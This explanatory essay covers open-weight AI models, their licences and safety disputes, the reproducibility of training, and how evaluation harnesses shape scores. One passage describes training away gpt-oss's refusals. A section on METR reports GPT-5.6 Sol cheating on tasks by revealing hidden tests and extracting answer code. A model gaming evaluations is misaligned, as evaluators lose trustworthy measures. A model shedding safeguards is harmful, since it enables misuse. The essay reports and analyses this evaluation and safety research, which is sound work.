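Knowing that OpenAI had filtered biology data out of gpt-oss's training set would not have told anyone how the model behaves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced. The researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests, but the two models performed about equally well. OpenAI had the data, code and weights for both models and still had to run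 an experiment to find out what the filtering had achieved. Outsiders with only the weights can also run experiments, and interpretability researchers have traced some behaviours to particular activations, but they have no method that would explain a whole model or assure a user that the developer did not train in some hidden behaviour.

### Permissive and restricted licences

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek': Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro debuts as the top open weights model*, explains that businesses can download it, fine-tune it and run it in their products without paying Xiaomi. In 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 under an MIT licence with one added paragraph. It then wrote a stricter licence for Kimi K3.

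| Clause | MIT (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Kimi K3 License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, modification and redistribution | Allowed for any purpose | Allowed, subject to the display clause | Allowed, subject to the clauses below |
| Selling access to the model | No condition | No separate agreement needed | Separate agreement with Moonshot needed before any commercial use, if the host and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months |
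| Showing the model's name | Not required | "Kimi K2" on commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | "Kimi K3", at the same thresholds |
| Internal use | No condition | No display required | Exempt from both requirements |

The K3 hosting clause applies to businesses that Moonshot calls "model as a service," meaning those that give third parties meaningful control over the model's inputs, parameters or training data. It does not cover a finished product with the model built in, or a service that only relays requests to another host. A bank that uses K3 only for its own staff has no obligations to Moonshot. A shopping app with 150 million monthly users must display the name "Kimi K3" but needs no agreement. A cloud company with $25 million in annual revenue needs an agreement even if it earns only a few thousand dollars from K3, because the clause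 counts all its revenue.

Graham and Xu call the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. They expect Moonshot to use the agreements to get a share of the hosts' revenue. Most of the seven hosts that Willison found charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. That would fit with revenue sharing, but the hosts may also have just matched Moonshot's prices.

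Even the milder K2 clause divided people who work with licences. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, classes it as permissive in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a message to an Open Source Initiative mailing list, Stef reports that others consider the display requirement an extra restriction that the Open Source Definition does not allow. K3's weights are more clearly available rather than open, because the licence requires one kind of business to get Moonshot's consent for commercial use. Moonshot calls them "open weight", though Willison credits the company for not calling the licence open source.

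*The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, surveys the licensing of 68 models as of 2026, of which 28 were closed. Of the other 40, half had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative and half had a restricted one. None of the 40 met either of the G7's two fuller categories, which also require training code. DeepSeek arguably came closest, because it had published code for reinforcement learning and distillation, though not for the whole training process. RedMonk chose the sample for competitive relevance and left out the best-known models released with data, code and weights, which are OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The survey's findings therefore apply only to leading commercial models.

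### The safety dispute

Both sides of the dispute about open weights agree that a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, see what a model is doing on someone else's server, or stop a holder from training the model to ignore its safeguards. Because the developer cannot see how the model is used, it cannot notice a crime in progress and close the account. Wallace and colleagues confirmed on gpt-oss that training can remove safeguards. After further training that rewarded compliance, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

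Critics of open releases conclude that a developer should assume anyone with the weights can use everything the model can do, including what the published version refuses. Kimi K3 hardly needed tampering, because it already helped with software exploits and offensive cyber operations without refusing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* summarises these findings, which come from tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights.

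The agencies also tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Forkast reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for leading US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The average suggests that K3 is well behind the frontier, but an attacker who can run a model privately can try as often as their computing budget allows and needs to succeed only once. However, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, and a simulated network is easier to attack repeatedly than a defended one. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as planned.

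Supporters of open weights point to uses that only downloadable weights allow. A hospital can process patient records on its own machines, and researchers can examine a model without giving its developer a say in what they publish. A company that builds a product on downloaded weights also can't lose the model because the company's owner quarrels with the supplier, the way Cursor nearly did. Supporters add that interfaces offer less protection than their providers claim, because users find wordings that get past the safeguards or split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. To account for this, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what a determined user could extract from the public service.

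The two forms of release still differ, although the objection about interfaces has force. A provider that offers a model through an interface can block a successful attack on its safeguards the same week it discovers it. For the largest weights, cost gives some protection, since someone who wants to misuse Kimi K3 has to buy or rent a very large server or find a careless host. But cost does little to stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, so the harm a particular release would add depends on what such groups can already do without it.

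### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases a model, minus the expected harm if it does not. Absolute risk is the expected harm from the model's capabilities, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk depends heavily on what attackers can already access. A release adds almost nothing if they can already download an equally capable model, but it could add a lot if the only comparable models are behind monitored interfaces.

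Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Under OpenAI's rules, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

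Wallace and colleagues tried to answer these questions by acting as a skilled group of attackers with millions of dollars to spend on computing but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology and hacking with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software. They gave it a web browser and specialist questions for biology, and a command line and 264 exercises from security competitions for hacking.

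The biology training improved the model somewhat, though much of the gain came from answering questions it had previously refused. The fine-tuned model beat o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, by one point on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge but scored lower on the company's other three tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

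The training produced almost no improvement in hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below those of o3. No model completed any task on the simulated networks without hints. The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

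OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk and published the model. The comparison with other open models supports this conclusion fairly well, because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and the other models would probably have narrowed the gap with the same fine-tuning. The absolute estimates are weaker, since the researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their harness was simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the filtered biology texts. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, although SecureBio took part in some of the tests.

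A rule based only on marginal risk can also let the total risk grow through a series of small increases, as Wallace and colleagues themselves point out. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model scores two points higher than the best one already available on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds very little, but together they raise the level available to everyone by 20 points. The researchers therefore recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. They also thought that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

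### How far downloadable models lag behind

Developers cannot rely on the gpt-oss results to judge newer downloadable models, the best of which are now more capable. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, compared with 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b. K2.6 is about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss and which scores 150.0. The index measures general ability, not knowledge of biology, so it doesn't show that K2.6 is dangerous.

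Edwards and Emberson estimated the current lag for Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months. The average difference in scores on the same day was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the average lag at three months.

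The four-month figure is a low estimate of how far open-weight models lag. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them from many random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required the best estimate of its score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and because closed developers don't always release their best models.

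The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Kimi K3, which came out after the four-month estimate, was close to the leading closed models in programming by Moonshot's own figures, scoring 67.5 on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 70.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was much further behind in the joint UK and US tests of hacking.

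For safety, the lag is roughly the time between a capability's first appearance behind an interface, where a provider can still restrict it, and its appearance in downloadable files, which nobody can withdraw. Software companies can use those months to find and fix the weaknesses that a new model can exploit. For hacking capabilities, that time may be getting shorter, despite K3's results. UK AISI tested two other downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on security tasks and simulated networks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found the gap to the best closed models had narrowed during the year. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with the developers of these models, but the finding is the institute's.

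## Inspectable code and the training data it depends on

Weights reveal little about how a developer made a model, so people who want to know often ask for its code. A developer that says "the code is open" may mean the deployment code, the training code, the harness, or the software that a provider runs around a hosted model. Only the training code shows how the developer made the model, and companies with leading models rarely publish it.

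### Four programs called "the code"

Deployment code shows how many layers a model has, the order in which it applies its tables of weights, and how it separates reasoning from tool calls in its output. It doesn't show where the numbers in those tables came from. Nearly every developer that publishes weights also publishes deployment code or helps an independent project write it. vLLM's *K2 Horizon 375B* gives the command for running the largest model from IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. The command spreads 379 billion stored parameters across eight processors and limits each conversation to 131,072 tokens. According to IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, llama.cpp, a program many people use to run models on personal computers, did not yet support the design of IFM's 32-billion-parameter model, so the institute published its own modified copy while it worked to get the changes into the main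 version.

Training code shows the developer's method, including the model's design, the size of each adjustment to the weights and when the developer switched to different data. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) names GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 as the strongest downloadable models at the time. Anyone can download and fine-tune them, but their developers have not released most of the training code and data. Most organisations that publish training code are research institutes and universities, such as IFM, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the Marin project at Stanford.

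A harness's source code shows which instructions and tools the model receives, which files leave the user's computer and when the program asks for permission to act. Companies often publish this code even when they keep the model closed. Google launched Gemini CLI, a client for its closed Gemini models, in June 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI also uses for Codex CLI. Anthropic, however, released its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025 under a licence that reserved all rights and made use subject to the company's commercial terms, so customers could install the program but not redistribute a modified version.

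Xiaomi publishes a harness and weights, but it released no training code with MiMo-V2.5-Pro. In June 2026 it released the harness, MiMo Code, under the MIT licence. MiMo Code is a modified version of OpenCode, an open source agent. Xiaomi reported in its MiMo announcement that the same model scored five points higher on two programming benchmarks in MiMo Code than in Claude Code, so the harness also affects test results.

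The provider's serving and filtering software would show a reader which hidden instructions the model receives and why the service refused a particular request. Large providers keep most of this software secret for both commercial and security reasons, since an attacker with a copy of the filters could test different wordings in private until one got through. Some providers publish parts of it, as xAI did when it began posting Grok's system instructions online in May 2025, after one of the incidents in which altered instructions reached users. Readers still cannot confirm that the servers use the published text.

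### What rebuilding a model requires

Someone who wants to rebuild a model needs the text the developer trained it on, in the same proportions. A list of sources is not enough, because websites change and disappear. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on Ai2's main family of language models, distinguishes a data pool from a data mix. The pool is all the cleaned text the developer could have used, and the mix is the text the model actually processed, including any documents the developer repeated. For the first stage of training, Olmo 3's pool has 9 trillion tokens and its mix about 6 trillion. Someone with only the pool would have to guess which 3 trillion or more tokens to leave out.

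The next requirement is the filtering code, which extracts text from web pages and documents, removes duplicates and discards low-quality text. Filtering the same pages with a minimum quality score of 0.6 instead of 0.5 produces a different dataset. Anyone with the final mix can train on it without the filtering code, but they need the code to check how the developer chose the text or to update the mix. Developers also increasingly generate training text with other models. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes IFM's software for this, which produced roughly 10 trillion tokens, and calls it the part of model development that open releases most rarely disclose.

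To reproduce a model, others need the training code, its settings and a record of what the developer did by hand. In the second stage of training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ai2 trained two copies on 100 billion tokens each and merged them. Anyone who ran the training program once from start to finish would get a different model.

Training also involves chance. The program fills the weights with random numbers at the start and shuffles the documents. The computer generates this randomness from numbers called random seeds, so reusing the seeds reproduces the starting weights and the document order. The result can still differ because computers round their calculations, which means that the order of addition can change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different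 orders, and small rounding differences can grow over many thousands of updates. It is therefore more realistic to aim for a model with nearly the same abilities than for an identical file.

The computing required follows from the size of the model and the amount of data:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a later Ai2 model, gives 2.6 × 10²³ for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. It gives 17.3 × 10²³ for the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Even with Alibaba's data and code, rebuilding this small Qwen model would take nearly seven times as much computing as rebuilding the Olmo model.

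Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, let people check a rebuild while it is still training. If the new model has much higher error than the original after 1,000 updates, something is wrong, and they can stop before spending the rest of the budget. Checkpoints also show when a model acquires an ability. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models to see whether abilities appear in a consistent order. The study had to use models with published checkpoints, and the largest of them has only 13 billion parameters.

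### Why training code gives a method and not the model

Each update to the weights during training uses a small batch of the data. In its simplest form, the update is:

new weights = old weights − *η* × *g*(old weights, batch)

Here *g* is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on the batch rises fastest, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The training code supplies *η* and the rule for calculating *g*, but the batch comes from the training data.

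Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and predicts *y* = *wx*. The training program sets *w* to 2 if the data consist of the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and to 3 if they consist of (1, 3) and (2, 6). Someone who has only the program cannot tell which value the developer's model contains, even after reading every line.

What a large model learns depends on its training data as well as its training code. The LLM360 research project trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, Crystal mostly on programming code and Amber mostly on ordinary language. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* includes both to examine how the choice of data affects learning. Other developers can still use published training code without the original data by applying it to their own text, but they will get a different model.

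### Olmo, the fullest release

Ai2 publishes nearly everything on the list of requirements for its Olmo (formerly OLMo) models. It released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. VentureBeat reports that Ai2 released it under the Apache 2.0 licence.

| Component | What Ai2 published for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|
| Weights | Base versions and versions trained further for reasoning, conversation or research on reinforcement learning |
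| Intermediate checkpoints | Checkpoints from every stage of training |
| Training data | The mixes for all three stages of base training, the larger pools behind them, and the data for later training |
| Data code | Programs for processing text, removing duplicates and assembling the mixes |
| Training code | OLMo-core for the base models and Open Instruct for later training |
| Evaluation code | A suite of tests and a program that removes test questions from training data |
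| Training logs | Records for both sizes |

Ettinger and colleagues also report that the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors. They put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. Training the base model took about 47 days and the later stages about 9. The cost excludes the research that produced the training recipe, so it is closer to the cost of repeating the work than to what Ai2 spent. Ai2's *Olmo 3* reports that the institute then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors to make Olmo 3.1, which would cost about $226,000 at the same hourly price.

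The resulting model was competitive with others of its size. In Ai2's own tests, Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1 on the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 70.9. Qwen 3 did better on a test of graduate-level science, scoring 67.3 to Olmo 3.1's 57.5. Both models were far smaller than leading downloadable models such as Kimi K3.

The newest Olmo models are much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro* (Ai2, 30 November 2026) presents five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 published the data, code and evaluation results, along with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Training the smallest model takes about a day on one server with eight processors, and training the largest takes about a week on sixteen such servers. A university laboratory could therefore repeat at least the smaller runs, which few could do with Olmo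 3. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points. This suggests that researchers can learn something about larger models from experiments on small ones, although the test covered a narrow range of sizes.

IFM has applied the same approach to a larger model. Its K2-Horizon family has six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, and Xing describes a release that includes the training data, logs, checkpoints and all the code. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, a Reuters story of 3 September 2026, described these parts as available from the start. But that month, IFM's model card for the largest model, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, offered only the final weights and listed the checkpoints, data and training code as coming later. By Xing's account,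 everything was available in November, about two months after the headline called the models fully open-source.

### INTELLECT-3: an open trainer and an inherited base model

INTELLECT-3, from the company Prime Intellect, is a reasoning model with 106 billion parameters. According to Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, the release includes the weights, the full training recipe, the environments used in training and the training program, prime-rl. However, Prime Intellect started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rather than training from scratch.

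Readers can learn a lot from prime-rl about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. One group of servers generates attempts, another updates the weights, and a coordinating program passes attempts and new weights between them. The model tries each problem 16 times. Each attempt's credit is its score minus the average score of the group:

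credit = score − average score of the 16 attempts

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed and a success counts as 1, each success gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 succeed, each gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem, so prime-rl stops using it.

The report also explains a fault that other developers would otherwise have to discover themselves. The two groups of servers can assign quite different probabilities to the same token even when they hold the same weights, and this mismatch could crash a training run after several days. To prevent this, Prime Intellect divides one probability by the other and ignores the token if the result is below 0.5 or above 5.

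This work took two months on 512 H200 processors, including trial runs. Another laboratory with similar hardware could repeat it using the published materials, but only by starting from Z.ai's weights. Z.ai released those weights without their training data, so Prime Intellect could not publish that data. Prime Intellect also fine-tuned the model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1, and DeepSeek has not published R1's training data either. Prime Intellect's claim to have released the full infrastructure used to create INTELLECT-3 is therefore true only of the training it carried out itself.

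The missing data also limits what the test results can show. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0 on the 2025 AIME questions, but outsiders cannot search Z.ai's data for those questions or similar ones. Z.ai's own finished version of GLM-4.5-Air scored 82.0. Both models came from the same base, so both could draw on anything the base had memorised. The six-point difference is therefore better evidence for Prime Intellect's training method than the score of 88.0 is for the model's mathematical ability.

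Even Ai2 sometimes builds on other developers' models. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from 1 December 2026, calls a research agent with 4 billion parameters "fully open" and links to its weights, code and data. The Japanese news site Gigazine (2026) reports that Ai2 made the agent by training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning. For this agent, "fully open" covers what Ai2 added, whereas for Olmo it also covers the base model.

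### The dispute over training data

*What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?* applies the four freedoms of free software to AI and concludes that a model without its training data does not grant the freedom to study and change it. Kalra (2025), in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, argues that researchers need the data and training code as well as the weights, because they have to replicate results to confirm them.

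Researchers can use training data to answer questions that they can't answer from the weights. With Olmo's data, they can check whether a sentence the model produced appears in the training text. Ai2 makes the stronger claim that users can trace Olmo 3's reasoning back to the data that produced it. However, a matching passage shows only that the model could have learned from it. To show that the passage made a difference, researchers would need to retrain the model without it.

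Access to training data also helps researchers avoid a serious experimental error, which is mistaking a model's recall of test material for new ability. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which rewarding a model for the wrong reasons improved its scores as much as rewarding correct answers. They link such results to contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in the training data. Further training may only prompt a contaminated model to recall what it has already seen. Because Ai2 had all of Olmo 3's earlier training data, it could remove overlapping questions before testing the effect of reinforcement learning.

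The other side argues that developers often cannot release their data, so a detailed description has to be enough. Kalra notes that the Open Source Initiative's definition and the EU's AI Act both accept documentation in place of the raw data. Privacy is sometimes a strong reason to withhold data. A hospital that trained a model on patient records could describe how it selected and processed them, but publishing the records would expose the patients, and nobody could recall the copies. A rule that required all the data would exclude the hospital's model even if the hospital released everything else.

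Copyright affects far more models. A company that is allowed to train on a book may not have the right to distribute copies of it. The law on training itself is also unsettled. *Open and Shut*, an essay in favour of models that anyone could rebuild, complains that a developer may scan a printed book for training but would break the licence by training on the e-book. The permission to scan comes from a 2025 ruling by one US district court in a case against Anthropic, and other courts need not follow that ruling. Publishing training data also increases a developer's risk of being sued, because authors can more easily find their own work in it.

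Size is a weaker objection. At about four bytes per token, Olmo 3's pool of 9 trillion tokens takes up roughly 36 terabytes, more than 500 times as much as the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model. Few people can store that much, but Ai2 lets anyone download it and also offers a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less equipment. Ai2's releases prove that a developer can publish the data for a capable model trained largely on public web pages, but not that every author whose work is in the data would agree to its distribution, or that a hospital could publish its own training data.

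Researchers learn a good deal from weights by running experiments on them, so the claim that study is impossible without the training data is too strong. But a description of the data is a poor substitute for the data itself when the question concerns a particular text. If a developer reported that 10% of the data came from scientific papers, a scientist still wouldn't know whether her own paper was among them. The developer could answer such questions without distributing the data by letting outsiders search it, although the outsiders would have to trust that the searchable copy was complete.

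Releasing the data does not make every step of its production repeatable either. *Open and Shut* points out that Ai2 used a mathematics dataset built with annotations from Meta's Llama, had Qwen write some of the mathematical training text, and took worked reasoning from GPT-4. Anyone can read the text these models produced for Olmo, but regenerating it would require the same versions of those models, and OpenAI has never released the weights of GPT-4.

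## Evaluation environments: tasks, scorers and hidden tests

Developers back their claims about a model with test scores, but a score depends on the test as well as the model. An outsider needs the evaluation environment that produced a score to check it. The environment's makers can publish or withhold each part of it, whether or not the developer releases the model's weights.

### The parts of an evaluation environment

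SWE-bench Verified is a widely used programming test of 500 problems, each taken from a fault that programmers reported and fixed in a public Python project. The task statement is the original report, and it comes with a copy of the project from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the scorer is a set of tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works. A solution succeeds only if every test passes. The reference answer, or gold patch, is the change the human programmers made.

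The same software setting can serve many tasks. A copy of a Python project used for one task could also be used for another, such as making the program faster, with a different scorer. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the environment (the world and the actions possible in it) from the task (the goal and the reward).

Whoever runs the test also chooses a harness, with its prompt and tools, and sets limits on time, tokens or money. Epoch AI publishes these choices for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the conversation ends at 1,000,000. A model that needed 1.2 million tokens to solve a problem would therefore fail it. Each test run also produces a log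 of what the model received, wrote and did.

Test makers can hide part of an evaluation environment from the model during an attempt, from the public, or from both. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) turns 1,000 research papers into environments in which a model tries to improve on the paper's method. Each environment contains a briefing, data, scoring files, a working copy of the original method and logs of how the environment was built. The average environment takes 32 measurements, half of which are hidden from the model so that it cannot tune its method to them. SWE-bench Verified also hides its tests during an attempt, but anyone can download them, so they are not a held-out set.

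The table compares SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath with the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games.

| Part | SWE-bench Verified | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statements | Public | Secret, but sent to the servers of the companies under test | 12 problems public, the rest secret, though OpenAI can see many of them |
| Harness and limits | Chosen by whoever runs the test | Public | Public |
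| Scorer | Public | Public formula | Public code, which needs the secret answers |
| Reference answers | Public | Not needed, because the game registers a win | Secret, apart from those to the public problems |
| Logs | Depends on who runs the test | Replays on the results pages | Viewable for the public problems |

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 70 of 100 tasks, and an outsider who runs the same model on the same tasks gets 55. Without the developer's harness, the outsider cannot tell whether the difference comes from a better prompt, a longer time limit, several attempts at each task, or a false claim. If the scorer is closed, then even with full logs the outsider could see what the model did but not why a particular attempt counted as a success.

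### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes tests of general reasoning. A model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and receives no instructions, so it has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the model took:

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions by the model)²

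A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits how much a model can gain by beating the baseline.

In September 2026, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for six settings of reasoning effort:

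| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

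The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing earlier material with a condensed version, a process called compaction. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

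OpenAI had described the cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI could make this diagnosis only because the foundation had published the harness, 25 of the games and logs of play. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but anyone else can repeat the comparison on those games.

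The ARC Prize Foundation had reasons for using a plain harness. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes harnesses that researchers built around three of the public games. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain their designers' understanding of particular games, and in April it ruled them out for official scores. This objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, whose memory features are for general use. The foundation now reports both results and labels them.

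Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's launch coverage did the same, according to its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol. That figure is better for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter results are closer to what a customer with OpenAI's own tools would get.

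Publishing a harness doesn't open everything that passes through it. Like users of Codex CLI, ARC Prize cannot see the model's reasoning, even though its own harness preserves it. Outsiders also cannot repeat the runs on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's published policy is to test with a single run, so it is unclear whether Astra really does better on the Standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), or whether one of the two runs was unusual. The policy also limits each semi-private run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more.

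### How the treatment of cheating changed METR's result

The rules for scoring can matter even more than the harness. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, gives models programming tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person needs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimate comes from fitting a curve of this form to the results:

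chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. A strong model succeeds at nearly all the short tasks, so its horizon depends mostly on a few long ones.

On some of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the environment instead of doing the work. In its post on the model, METR (2026) reports that Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, and in another task extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. It then calculated the horizon in three ways:

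| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives the model credit for finding flaws in the tests. The usual method is the easiest to defend because it counts only work done within the rules, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low.

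The two lower estimates also depend on METR's detection, since undetected cheating counts as a success in both. Someone who disagreed with METR about which attempts were cheating would need the logs to judge what the model had done and the outcome of every attempt to recalculate the horizon, because the published totals are not enough.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. It also acknowledges that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

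### Why evaluators keep tasks secret

Evaluators keep tasks secret mainly to prevent contamination, because anything they publish on the web can enter the next model's training data. OpenAI found signs of contamination in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task statement didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to that parameter and to the software version that introduced it.

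OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. Given only one problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the task description and the gold patch, including line numbers. OpenAI needed the published answers to recognise them in the replies, but it did not need access to its rivals' weights or training data.

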